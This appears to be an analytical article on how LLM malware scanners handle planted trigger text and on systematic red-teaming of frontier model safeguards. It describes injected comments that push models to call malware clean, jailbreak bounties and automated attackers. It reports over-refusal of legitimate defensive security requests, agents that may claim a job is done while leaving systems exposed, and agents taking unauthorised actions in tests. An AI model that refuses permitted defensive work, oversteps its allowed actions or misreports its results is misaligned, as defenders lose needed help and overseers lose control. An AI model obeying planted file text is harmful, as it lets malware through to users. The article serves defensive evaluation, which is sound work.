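| File hashes | Original sample and all test files | Edited samples and different variants |
| Settings | High effort, temperature unset, fallback off, no tools or memory | Different defaults |
| Number of runs | 20 per file in shuffled order, two technical failures repeated | Chance and selective reporting |
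| Refusal codes | 17 marked "bio", one with no category | Which safeguard acted |
| Raw outputs | All responses, in restricted storage | Errors in scoring |

The refusal category is more useful for comparisons than the explanation that comes with it. Anthropic warns developers that the wording of the explanation can change, so a program that searches for a particular sentence may stop working even if the safeguards haven't changed.

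A public check can record most of this with little effort. If the X user had posted such a record, other people could at least have tried the same test before Fable 5 went offline.

### A fixed set of tests for every release

A security team that depends on an LLM can turn these tests into a routine. It chooses a set of files once, keeps them unchanged and runs them whenever it considers a new model. A set of 20 might contain:

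- the Hades file and its three comparison files, from the two-by-two design
- the GuardBreaker script and three comparison files of the same kind
- five ordinary malware samples without trigger text
- six harmless packages, three of which process biological data
- one blank control

The team runs the current model and the new one on the same day. If their results differ, the likely cause is a difference between the models or their safeguards. If the current model's results have also changed since the last release, the team should look for a shared cause, such as a classifier update or a change in the team's scanner. The team puts new malware in a separate set so that the old results remain comparable.

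Running each file 20 times on each of the two models takes 800 requests. If requests average 20,000 input tokens and both models cost $10 per million input tokens, as Fable 5 and 5.1 do, the input costs $160, and output is extra. As of September, Anthropic also charged for refusals in the "bio" category that arrived before any output, but not for those in the "cyber" category. UK AISI's Inspect can run such a set with a single command, and UK AISI documents how Inspect logs the policy area behind each refusal.

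Classifiers can change between releases, so the team also needs a smaller weekly test. Running each of the four Hades files and the blank control five times takes 25 requests. A fall from five refusals in five runs to one would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.048). A team running this test in August would probably have noticed within a week if the biology update had a large effect on the file.

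Some results should raise an alarm even if they occur only once:

- The scanner lets a refused file through as clean.
- The new model gives a clean verdict on malware that the current model identifies.
- The provider refuses the blank control.
- A response carries an unexpected model name or a refusal code that the scanner doesn't know.

The team needs a threshold for deciding when a refusal rate has changed. With 20 runs per file, a rise from no refusals to five is just enough for a p-value below 0.05, and so is a fall from 18 refusals to 11. But with 20 files, a 5% threshold could produce up to one false alarm per release on average. The team can run any file that crosses the threshold another 20 times on both models and act only if the difference appears again. That would reduce false alarms to at most one in about 20 releases.

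A fall in refusals deserves as much attention as a rise. If a new model stops refusing the Hades file, it may have learned to analyse the code below the comment, or it may have started following the fake instructions in the comment and reporting the file as clean. A false clean report is worse than a refusal because nothing then prompts the scanner to send the file for further checks.

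## What have controlled experiments found?

Several groups have tested how models respond to misleading text in code. Some looked for refusals, and others looked for malware that a model wrongly called clean. None ran the full two-by-two comparison on a captured file with trigger text, but their results make the pause on Claude Fable 5 easier to interpret. They also show that a model can fail badly at malware analysis without refusing any files.

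### Weapons text on Claude Opus 4.6

Guzmán Lorenzo's study ran from 22 March to 5 April 2026, two months before the Hades attack. LLMs can often turn scrambled code back into readable code, and the study mainly tested whether false variable names planted in the original would survive in the reconstruction. The names usually survived. Most of the tests used a harmless program that draws a network of linked points. Guzmán Lorenzo made versions of it with various additions, some of which contained weapons-related text.

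The study had two phases. In the exploratory phase, Guzmán Lorenzo manually gave files to Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, where the model could open files and run commands. This phase had 28 runs, mostly one per version. In the second phase, a script sent the code through Anthropic's API, without tools, three to six times per condition, for a total of 183 runs on Opus 4.6 and nine on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

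Opus 4.6 dismissed the inert text as dead code or prompt injection in all seven exploratory tests, but only two of the designs contained weapons strings, and one of those also contained other additions. If each design ran once, weapons text was tested only twice, and no refusals in two runs is compatible with a refusal rate of up to 84%.

Functions that behaved like malware had a much clearer effect, as did the wording of the request. These are the API results for Opus 4.6:

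| File | Request | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Readable code with malware-like functions | Ordinary | 3 of 3 |
| Scrambled harmless code with misleading names | Ordinary | 0 of 5 |
| The same harmless code | Security-themed | 5 of 5 |
| The same harmless code | Practical | 1 of 5 |
| Scrambled code with malware-like functions and misleading names | Ordinary | 5 of 5 |

Haiku 4.5 also refused the readable malware-like functions in three runs out of three.

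The scoring makes these counts less certain than they look. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained phrases such as "I won't", "malware", "compromised" or "do not run". A good analysis of malicious code would probably contain at least one of the last three, and the program would then count it as a refusal. Guzmán Lorenzo read ten of the answers, including some from the security-themed runs, and agreed with the program on all ten. That is reassuring, but the error rate could still be as high as 31%.

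One person, Guzmán Lorenzo, designed the files, ran the tests and scored the answers. The raw output of all 192 API runs is public, so others can rescore it. The exploratory sessions have no published transcripts, so nobody else can check what Opus 4.6 wrote about the weapons text.

The change of interface between the phases may also have affected the results. Opus 4.6 refused to analyse the file in the last row of the table in all five API runs, but analysed it in Claude Code. The model may respond differently when it has tools and opens a file itself. But there was only one run in Claude Code, and even if the interface made no difference, there was a one-in-six chance that the only analysis in six runs would be the one in Claude Code.

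### A captured sample on several models

The software company JFrog tested a file closely related to the Hades file (Cohen, 2026, *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*). It came from an npm package in the same series of attacks and ran when a developer installed the package. The file opened with a long passage made to look like classified documents about weapon systems, followed by the scrambled malicious code.

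Cohen gave this file to several models through chat apps and APIs, in Claude Code and on a local machine. Safeguards blocked Claude in every setting. They blocked Gemini through its API but not in its chat app. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the file to the end and pointed out the planted text and the malicious code.

In the blocked cases, the model had often begun a good analysis. Cohen describes watching it note the suspicious code, the scrambling and even the planted passage, which means it had recognised the trick, before a safeguard replaced the whole answer with a refusal. A classifier that checks answers as the model writes them would have this effect.

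This is the best public evidence that trigger text from real malware can stop some models and not others, but Cohen doesn't give the model versions or the number of runs. The post appeared on 15 June, when Fable 5 had been offline for three days, so "Claude" may have meant an earlier model. Cohen also doesn't report a run with the weapons passage removed, so the malicious code alone might have caused Claude's blocks, although Cohen attributes them to the passage.

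### Why Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 may have differed

Opus 4.6 shrugged off weapons text in the spring, and in June a Fable 5 chat paused on a file that contained it. The two tests differed in nearly every respect:

| | Opus 4.6 test | Fable 5 check |
|---|---|---|
| Date | March or April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Interface | Claude Code, with tools | Probably the chat app |
| Program | Harmless drawing program | Hades malware |
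| Text | Guzmán Lorenzo's own weapons-related strings | The attackers' long comment, with fake system instructions |
| Runs with weapons text | Probably two | One reported |
| Result | No refusal | "Chat paused" |

The results may not conflict, because there were so few runs. If both models refused such files half the time, there would be a one in eight chance of seeing no refusals in two runs on Opus 4.6 (one in four) and a refusal in a single run on Fable 5 (one in two).

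The malicious code is another simple explanation. Guzmán Lorenzo's weapons strings were in a harmless program, while the Hades file steals passwords and keys. Opus 4.6 refused malware-like functions through the API with no weapons text in the file, so it might have refused the Hades file too. The June check had no comparison file, so it can't rule this out.

If the weapons text did cause the pause, the safeguards are the most likely reason the results differed. The pause probably came from one of Fable 5's unusually strict classifiers, whereas Guzmán Lorenzo observed the model's own judgement that the text was an injection. Fable 5 might have made the same judgement, as the models in Cohen's test seem to have done, if a classifier hadn't stopped it. In that case, the newer model was no worse at recognising the trick, but its users didn't see its answer.

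Nobody outside Anthropic can switch off Fable 5's classifiers to test whether they cause a refusal. But a tester with approved access to Mythos 5, the same model with looser safeguards, could send both the same file. If Mythos 5 analysed it and Fable 5 didn't, the safeguards would be responsible. Larger studies don't always separate blocks by safeguards from the model's own refusals. Weidener and colleagues, for instance, put answers blocked by a provider's filter in the same class as refusals the model wrote.

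The evidence on whether the interface matters is mixed. The interface made a difference for Gemini in Cohen's test and perhaps for Opus 4.6 in Guzmán Lorenzo's, but Claude's safeguards triggered in every setting Cohen tried. If Cohen's Claude tests included Fable 5, the chat app was not the reason for the pause.

The texts can't be compared on the present evidence, because no one has reported giving two of them to the same model under the same conditions. The X user's wording is also unknown, and wording mattered a great deal in Guzmán Lorenzo's study. A short string in a program is easy to dismiss as irrelevant, while a long passage of fake instructions and weapons content takes up much of what the model or the classifier reads. The GuardBreaker comment, which ESET describes as a decoy request for guidance, differs from both.

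The simplest useful experiment would send the Hades file and its three comparison files to both models through the API on the same day. This would rule out the date, the interface, the text and the request as explanations. Any remaining difference would come from the models or their safeguards, and the refusal codes would often show which.

### Refusals without any trigger text

A model may refuse to help a defender even when nobody has planted anything in the file. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 requests from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The requests went to three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

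By the study's count, the models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The rate depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a computer's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

If a model often refuses malware questions anyway, as the refusal rate of about a third suggests, one refusal of a file containing weapons text is weak evidence that the text caused the refusal. The malware category is broad, though, because a program assigned any request containing a word such as "malware" or "virus" to it. Many of the students may have asked general questions rather than submitted a file.

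The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words like "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. Campbell and colleagues take this as a sign that the models respond to how much a request resembles an attack and give too little weight to its purpose. The words only partly explain the refusals. A statistical model that predicted refusals from the meaning of the whole request scored 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while one that used only the attack words and claims of permission scored 0.57.

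Surprisingly, the refusal rate was higher when students said they were on the defending team or had authorisation (21.8%) than when they didn't (11.6%). People may mention permission mainly when they ask for something risky, which could explain the gap. Campbell and colleagues therefore had an LLM rewrite the same requests without the claims, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence that the claims themselves raise refusals, because the tasks stayed the same, but the rewriting could also change other wording. In the one example the paper prints, the new version also replaced a phrase about training competitors with a vaguer one about improving skills.

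The paper reports a 50% refusal rate for requests with both attack words and a claim of permission. Judging from the paper's other percentages, this group had only about ten requests, so the true rate could be much lower or higher.

The overall rate is uncertain too, because the study scored refusals by keyword and included vague, unhelpful answers. Three of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand. The keyword method classified half of them as refusals, compared with 35% by majority vote of the human labellers. The reported agreement of 80% implies 35 false alarms and five missed refusals. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper limits, but that doesn't quite follow, because the method found refusals in 50% of the sample and only 12.2% of the full set. The sample can't have been typical, so its error rate may not apply to the rest.

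Also, some of the refusals may not have been mistakes. The study treats all the requests as legitimate because they came from a supervised competition. But the example request in the paper is for a program that tries default passwords on every web application in a network, and a model can't determine from the request alone who will use the program.

The models in this study are old, and only some later results on wording agree with it. Guzmán Lorenzo's security-themed request drew more refusals from Opus 4.6, which is consistent with the study. But in biology, Weidener and colleagues found that different system prompts barely changed the refusal rates of two Claude models. A scanner's system prompt often describes the model as an authorised security tool. A team can easily check whether that description reduces or increases refusals by running a few files with and without it.

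Refusals matter most when a team has little time to work around them. In IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos says a team in the middle of an incident can't have a model refusing its requests. A person can rephrase the question or use another tool, but Campbell and colleagues point out that an automated agent may do neither, and may report that the job is done while leaving a system exposed.

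### Malware that models call clean

Other text in malware aims for a false clean verdict, and researchers have measured this failure more thoroughly than refusals.

In March 2026, Cloudflare found a script on its network with thousands of lines of comments in several languages, all assuring AI reviewers that the code was harmless. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes the experiment that followed, which used 100 scripts the company had already confirmed as malicious or abusive, mostly phishing pages and tools for hiding internet traffic. Cloudflare made 23 versions of each script, with different numbers of reassuring comments in five languages, and sent them to seven models in 18,400 API calls. The report doesn't name the models but divides them into three frontier models and four cheaper ones.

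The comments had little effect on the frontier models, which detected 61% to 67% of the scripts without comments and 64% to 67% with 20 comments. With 1,000 comments, they detected 68% to 76%, apparently because so many assurances looked suspicious. One of the cheaper models fell from 90% to 67% with 20 comments, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Another rose from 65% to 75% with 20 comments and to 91% with 1,000. Of the remaining two, one rose and the other fell with 20 comments, each by five or six percentage points.

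The size of the file mattered far more. A megabyte (MB) is about a million characters of code, and a kilobyte (KB) about a thousand:

| File size | Scripts | Detected without comments | Detected with 1 comment | Detected with 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100 to 500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB to 1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1 to 3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
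| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

The models missed more than 80% of the malicious scripts over 3 MB, even without added comments. This is partly because Cloudflare had to shorten 47 of the scripts to fit the models' context windows, so the models may never have received the harmful part of some scripts. But Cloudflare also saw misses when the whole script fitted, and attributes these to the large amount of harmless library code around the malicious lines.

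File size probably also explains another of Cloudflare's main findings, that a small share of comments deceives models best. Average detection was 67.3% without comments but 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the file. A few comments are most likely to fall below 1% when the file is very large, and the models did badly on very large files anyway. About a third of the scripts were over 3 MB. If these supplied just over half of the results in the under-1% group, their size alone would account for the whole fall. The table supports this explanation, since average detection across all 100 scripts was about 67% both without comments and with 20.

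Cloudflare tested no harmless scripts, so a model that labelled everything malicious would have scored 100%. A rise in detection may therefore only mean that the model was more likely to label any script with odd comments malicious, even a harmless one.

Cisco Talos's *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) traces four families of malware in which attackers left messages to AI analysts, with 84 samples from January 2025 to July 2026. The earliest family carried a two-line comment telling AI models there was no need to analyse the script. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine unrelated scripts by at least four attackers.

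In Talos's tests, the most effective techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs, so a typical text would do worse. This is not a refusal rate, because it doesn't separate runs that gave no verdict from runs that wrongly called the malware clean, and either can help an attacker. The 84 samples are the malware Talos collected, not the number of test runs. Fetterman calls the technique cheap but inconsistent, and notes that the text has to be readable to work, which also makes it easy to find.

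Success depends greatly on the model. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *ALIBI*, added text to Windows malware that presented it as legitimate software, without changing what the program did. They used 35 files that Gemini 2.5 Pro had originally identified as malicious, and gave each altered file once to three models. The published percentages and averages imply these verdicts:

| Model | Malicious | Suspicious | Unknown | Clean |
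|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 10 | 22 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the oldest of the three, changed its verdict from malicious to clean on 30 of the 35 files. GPT-5.5 Pro and Opus 4.7 never called a file clean, but they often called one only "suspicious", which could put it further down an analyst's queue. Either model may have rated some of these files only suspicious from the start, because the study used Gemini's original verdicts as the baseline for all three models. Of 40 malicious Linux files, Gemini called 16 clean and the other two models called none clean.

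Direct orders were much less effective. Text that told Gemini 2.5 Pro how to classify the file changed none of the 35 verdicts to clean. Check Point Research described an early example of such an order in 2025, in malware called Skynet, and according to Choi and colleagues it also failed. A model that ignores direct orders may therefore still be misled by a false description.

Choi and colleagues found that a warning helped, but not enough. When they told Gemini to treat all text in the file as the attacker's and to verify any claims, the number of clean verdicts fell from 29 to 15 out of 35. (The 29 comes from a rerun of the test without the warning, which had first given 30.) They recommend that ordinary software check such claims before the model reads them, for example by verifying the digital signature of a program said to come from a known company.

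### What a count of refusals leaves out

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a definite answer on all 35 altered files, but it classified 30 pieces of malware as clean. A test that counted only refusals would have given it a perfect score.

Suppose a security team tests two models on 100 malicious files, with invented numbers. Model A correctly identifies 60 and refuses to analyse 40. Model B also identifies 60 but calls the other 40 clean. If the scanner sends refused files to an analyst, A is safer, because the 40 files B calls clean reach the company's developers. Counting only refusals would make B look better.

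Studies of detection can miss refusals. Cloudflare recorded refusals and answers in the wrong format under one label, "UNKNOWN", and left malformed answers out of the detection rates it calculated for different shares of comments. It also reports that two of the frontier models sometimes returned garbled text or refusals when a script contained 1,000 comments. The scanner got no usable verdict from those runs, but they don't lower a rate calculated only from usable answers.

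*LCC-LLM* (2026) describes a system that uses LLMs to build a collection of malware analyses. The models occasionally refused because the work involved malicious code. The software checked for empty answers and standard refusal phrases, and automatically discarded those attempts. This makes sense for a training set, which needs good examples, but anyone judging the models by the finished collection would wrongly conclude that they had never refused.

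## What does systematic red-teaming do that a public check does not?

The X user started with a file that was in the news and looked at what one model did with it. A red team starts with a harm it wants to prevent and searches for ways in which a model could cause it. The work takes days or weeks instead of minutes, and a thorough exercise has eight steps:

1. Define the harm and the attacker.
2. Build matching sets of harmful and legitimate requests.
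3. Decide what access the testers get.
4. Attack the model with scripts and with skilled people.
5. Score the results by rules written in advance.
6. Run the same tests on other models.
7. Fix the weaknesses and test again.
8. Publish the methods along with the results.

Developers describe such exercises in the system cards for new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has more than 300 pages and covers the model the X user tried.

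### The harm, the attacker and the tasks

AI developers worry that a model will help someone attack a computer or build a weapon, while security teams worry that a model will refuse to read malware that contains trigger text and that the malware will then get through. Stricter safeguards against helping attackers can make the security teams' problem worse. System cards deal almost entirely with the developers' worry.

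For Fable 5, Anthropic assumed a determined attacker who can build custom software around the model. A task-specific jailbreak lets such an attacker complete one kind of attack, while a universal jailbreak allows most or all kinds. Anthropic expected the safeguards to hold for several days against top experts attacking continuously, though it did not expect them to be perfect. Testers can disprove that expectation by breaking the safeguards sooner.

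Anthropic then wrote a series of realistic attack tasks, such as exploiting a software flaw or compromising a target system. It made them easy enough that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete them, so if Fable 5 fails one, the likely reason is a refusal or a block rather than a lack of skill.

Most weapons tests are instead meant to measure how much the model could contribute to a weapon if nothing stopped it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes two exercises from the newer card's section on biological threats. In each exercise, 16 people worked with Mythos 5.2 on a scenario, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare earths. Afterwards, 13 people in the virus exercise and 14 in the rare earths exercise said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

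Those results help Anthropic decide how strong the safeguards should be, but they don't show how the safeguards respond to a passage about weapons in someone else's file. The Fable 5 card also has no separate section on nuclear weapons, the subject of the GuardBreaker comment, although its general tests of harmful requests may cover them.

### Measuring both kinds of error

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests. Testers can catch this only by including legitimate requests, which should resemble the harmful ones in subject and vocabulary. For trigger text, a good pair would be a person who asks for help with a weapon and an analyst who submits a file containing someone else's request for such help.

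Even a low false-positive rate can affect many people, because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the safeguards block 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. They would block 99 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones out of every 100,000, so about 91% of the blocked requests would be harmless.

Anthropic tested both kinds of request in 16 policy areas and seven languages. For Fable 5, the classifiers and the fallback to Opus 4.8 were active:

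| Model and interface | Harmful requests that got an unsafe answer | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, API | 3.06% | 0.01% |
| Fable 5, chat app | 1.49% | 0.49% |
| Opus 4.8, API | 2.54% | 0.35% |
| Opus 4.8, chat app | 1.21% | 0.49% |
| Sonnet 4.6, API | 2.29% | 0.40% |
| Sonnet 4.6, chat app | 1.71% | 0.91% |

On harmful requests alone, Sonnet 4.6 looks the safest of the three models through the API and Fable 5 the least safe. But Sonnet 4.6 also refused about 40 times as many harmless requests. With the chat app's system prompt, Fable 5 gave roughly half as many unsafe answers but refused about one in 200 harmless requests, up from one in 10,000.

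The 0.01% is much lower than the rate in the anonymous *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, in which the safeguards blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions, but the two tests used different questions and different definitions. The anonymous tester counted every block. Anthropic counted prompts that the model "declined to engage with", which presumably excludes those where a classifier blocked Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 then answered.

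Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a test in which the harmful and legitimate requests are more alike. Anthropic collected real requests to find software vulnerabilities and sorted them by whether the user supplied source code or a compiled program. Defenders usually have the source code, while attackers more often have only the compiled version, so the safeguards should allow the source-code requests and block the compiled-program ones. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer of the source-code requests than Fable 5 did. Sonnet 5 let some of the compiled-program requests through.

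Anthropic also sampled cybersecurity sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had an LLM pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

The vulnerability requests came from real traffic, which is more varied than anything a tester would invent. But Anthropic's own monitoring had selected them, which may have biased the test. Requests that the monitoring missed are not in the test, and the classifiers may miss similar ones.

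### Access to the safeguards

Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards work in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate LLM, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. Testers with access to the logs could find out which stage reacted to a file, whereas the X user saw only the message "Chat paused".

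Red teams can also test a model with its safeguards switched off, which shows what the safeguards prevent. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 gained full control of the program on more than half of the flaws. With Fable 5's safeguards on, Anthropic recorded blocks in 407 of 410 runs, but the blocks came after an average of 27 turns, so someone who watched only the opening exchanges might have concluded that nothing would stop the model.

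Jailbreak tests with and without classifiers measure different things, so their results don't belong in one ranking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect it in ordinary use. OpenAI points out that this measures only one layer of its protection. Anthropic's main jailbreak tests of Fable 5 included the classifiers, so comparing the two companies' figures would reveal little about which product is harder to misuse.

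### Scripts and skilled people

Scripts can make more attempts than people, and can repeat them exactly on the next model. Anthropic built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 without safety training and gave it up to 400 turns per task. The attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of the tasks. With their usual safeguards, Opus 4.8 completed 57% and Opus 4.7 completed 73%. SC Media quotes Anthropic's warning that most of these tasks were simple and unlike real attacks.

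Skilled red-teamers can invent jailbreaks that a scripted check does not include. One outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful cybersecurity requests with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of them. UK AISI tested the same launch version of the safeguards and within a few hours developed a new jailbreak that got answers to single questions about attacks. Known jailbreaks are a reasonable minimum test, but a score of 0% on them is weak evidence that the safeguards will hold against an expert who adapts.

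The Anthropic card lists these attempts to break the cybersecurity safeguards. The security company Gray Swan ran the two bounties, which pay people for successful jailbreaks:

| Tester | Target | Amount of testing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of tasks completed |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two task-specific jailbreaks |
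| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days on one approach, about five on another | One exploit of a Firefox flaw and several simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |
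| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | No task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful request answered |

A large number of attempts can make a result seem more precise than it is. Anthropic estimates that the 100,000 public attempts took about 1,000 hours, or 36 seconds each, so many were probably small variations on earlier ones. The rule of thumb 3/n, which would put the private bounty's success rate below 0.15% per submission, assumes independent attempts of equal quality, but attackers learn from their failures. Even after 2,000 failed attempts, someone may find a jailbreak that works almost every time.

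Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) repeated Anthropic's statement that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. Most of those hours probably came from the public bounty, whose participants attacked Opus 4.8. That model had the same classifier as Fable 5 but a different probe, because Anthropic has to train a probe for each model. Bounty participants also had no API access, so they couldn't automate their attacks as much as a well-equipped attacker could.

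### Scoring rules and repeated attempts

A test's result can depend on how testers define success. UK AISI got harmful answers to single questions from Fable 5 but could not reliably get it to complete a long attack. A tester could accurately report that the safeguards failed within hours if any harmful answer counted, or that they held for days if only complete attacks counted. Testers therefore have to define success before they start.

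The number of attempts matters as much. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model passes only if it gives no unsafe help across n attacks. If 100 independent attacks each had a 1% chance of success, the model would resist all of them only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 attacks that used hidden instructions, and estimated an 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's result looks far more reassuring as a per-attempt rate, which would be about 0.6% if every attempt were equally likely to succeed.

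OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks exaggerates Astra's progress over earlier GPT models. The jailbreaks came from automated attackers tasked with defeating those earlier models, which were therefore almost bound to score badly, as OpenAI acknowledges. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of Astra's training, to check that Astra had not simply learned to recognise the attacks it was trained on.

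### How Cisco's test design changed the ranking

In May 2026, Cisco published tests of 15 closed models, meaning models that outsiders can use but not download. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026) gives the scale as 30,090 single-turn prompts, each a lone request, and 6,986 multi-turn attacks across 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could respond to the model's answers. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that got the model to do what it should have refused. The ranks in this table apply only to the six models listed:

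| Model | Single-turn success rate | Rank (1 = most resistant) | Multi-turn success rate | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 1 | 11.2% | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 2 | 24.7% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 3 | 16.2% | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 4 | 73.4% | 5 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 5 | 7.9% | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 6 | 88.3% | 6 |

A company choosing between GPT-5.4 and Nova 2 Lite would pick GPT-5.4 based on the single-turn results but Nova 2 Lite based on the multi-turn results. The results also depended on the models' settings. Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate fell from 88.3% to 43.5% with reasoning switched on.

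Nova 2 Lite's fall shows that the two tests differed in their requests, attack methods or scoring, as well as in the number of turns. An attacker who can continue a conversation can also stop after one prompt, so extra turns alone shouldn't make an attack less successful. The gap between a model's two scores therefore doesn't isolate how much persistence helps an attacker, though the finding that test design changes the ranking still holds.

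Nova 2 Lite's first place is also uncertain. If Cisco divided the multi-turn attacks evenly, each model faced about 466, and the difference between Nova 2 Lite and Claude Opus 4.5 has a p-value of about 0.09. That calculation treats every attack as independent, but attacks within one conversation are not, so the true p-value is probably higher. Nova 2 Lite's lead over GPT-5.4 is much too large to be due to chance.

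These rates cover only harmful requests, so Nova 2 Lite might have done well in long conversations partly by refusing too much. Testing it on legitimate requests would show whether it refuses those too.

Cisco advises buyers to look closely at any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points, as they do for eight of the 15 models. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* notes that neither NIST's risk framework nor the EU AI Act specifies which kind of test to run. It also quotes Cisco's Amy Chang, who says that extra filters around a model reduce the risk but don't remove it. Cisco sells such protection, but the point is relevant here because a customer's product may have filters that change these rates.

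Biology tests of a newer model also gave conflicting results. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI's own tests found little change from GPT-6 Astra. One outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, while another, SecureBio, found both gains and losses.

### Fixing and retesting

When a red team finds a weakness, the developer can retrain the model or adjust a classifier, and the team then repeats the attack. OpenAI keeps jailbreaks from earlier rounds and runs them on new models to check whether old weaknesses have returned. Its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed that resistance to jailbreaks had declined, and OpenAI changed the model's refusal boundary for high-risk requests. thezvi thinks this solved only part of the problem.

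After every fix, testers have to rerun the legitimate requests as well as the harmful ones, because the easiest fix is to block more requests overall. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in July, for example, had the side effect of blocking more harmless coding and debugging requests. For a malware scanner, the legitimate requests should include files with trigger text.

Testers may also need to adapt old attacks, not just rerun them. Trajectory Labs had developed its Firefox jailbreak on an earlier version of the safeguards and took five days to adapt it to the launch version. If the testers had only repeated the original attack, they might have declared the weakness fixed.

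### What government testers publish

UK AISI often publishes the limits of its tests along with the results. It described its findings on Fable 5's safeguards as interim, from a short period of testing that was still under way at launch. It also warned against comparing Fable 5 with other models by the time its experts needed.

That warning applies to comparing Fable 5 with GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI had supplied. UK AISI had reported no such result for Fable 5 by the time that model launched, but the testing conditions differed too much to show that Fable 5's safeguards were stronger.

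UK AISI measures offensive skill on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with planted weaknesses. It reports in the Anthropic card that Mythos 5 completed one range in six of ten attempts and reached step 21 of 23 on a harder one. It adds that the ranges have no active defenders, alarms have no consequences, and the model starts inside the network. These details show that the result applies to small, weakly defended networks.

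The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, has also tested Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reports CAISI's favourable view in one sentence, without numbers or methods.

Governments also depend on developers for access to models. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that UK AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. In an earlier exercise, AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic had paused some outside cybersecurity tests. Help Net Security reports that UK AISI was again among the testers before the release of Fable 5.2, along with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a group called Frontier Design.

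### The limits of systematic work

Outsiders can seldom repeat these tests, because developers keep most of the harmful prompts secret. This secrecy is reasonable, since publishing the prompts would help attackers and let developers train their models on the test, but it means readers have to trust totals they can't rescore. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, reviewed the Fable 5 card for the transparency of its documentation but did not test the model (*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

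Developers also choose much of what outsiders test. OpenAI supplied the queries for UK AISI's work on GPT-5.5, and Anthropic gave several of its outside testers examples of tasks it wanted the safeguards to block. Supplying the tasks makes results easier to compare, but outside testers are then likely to miss dangers the developer overlooked.

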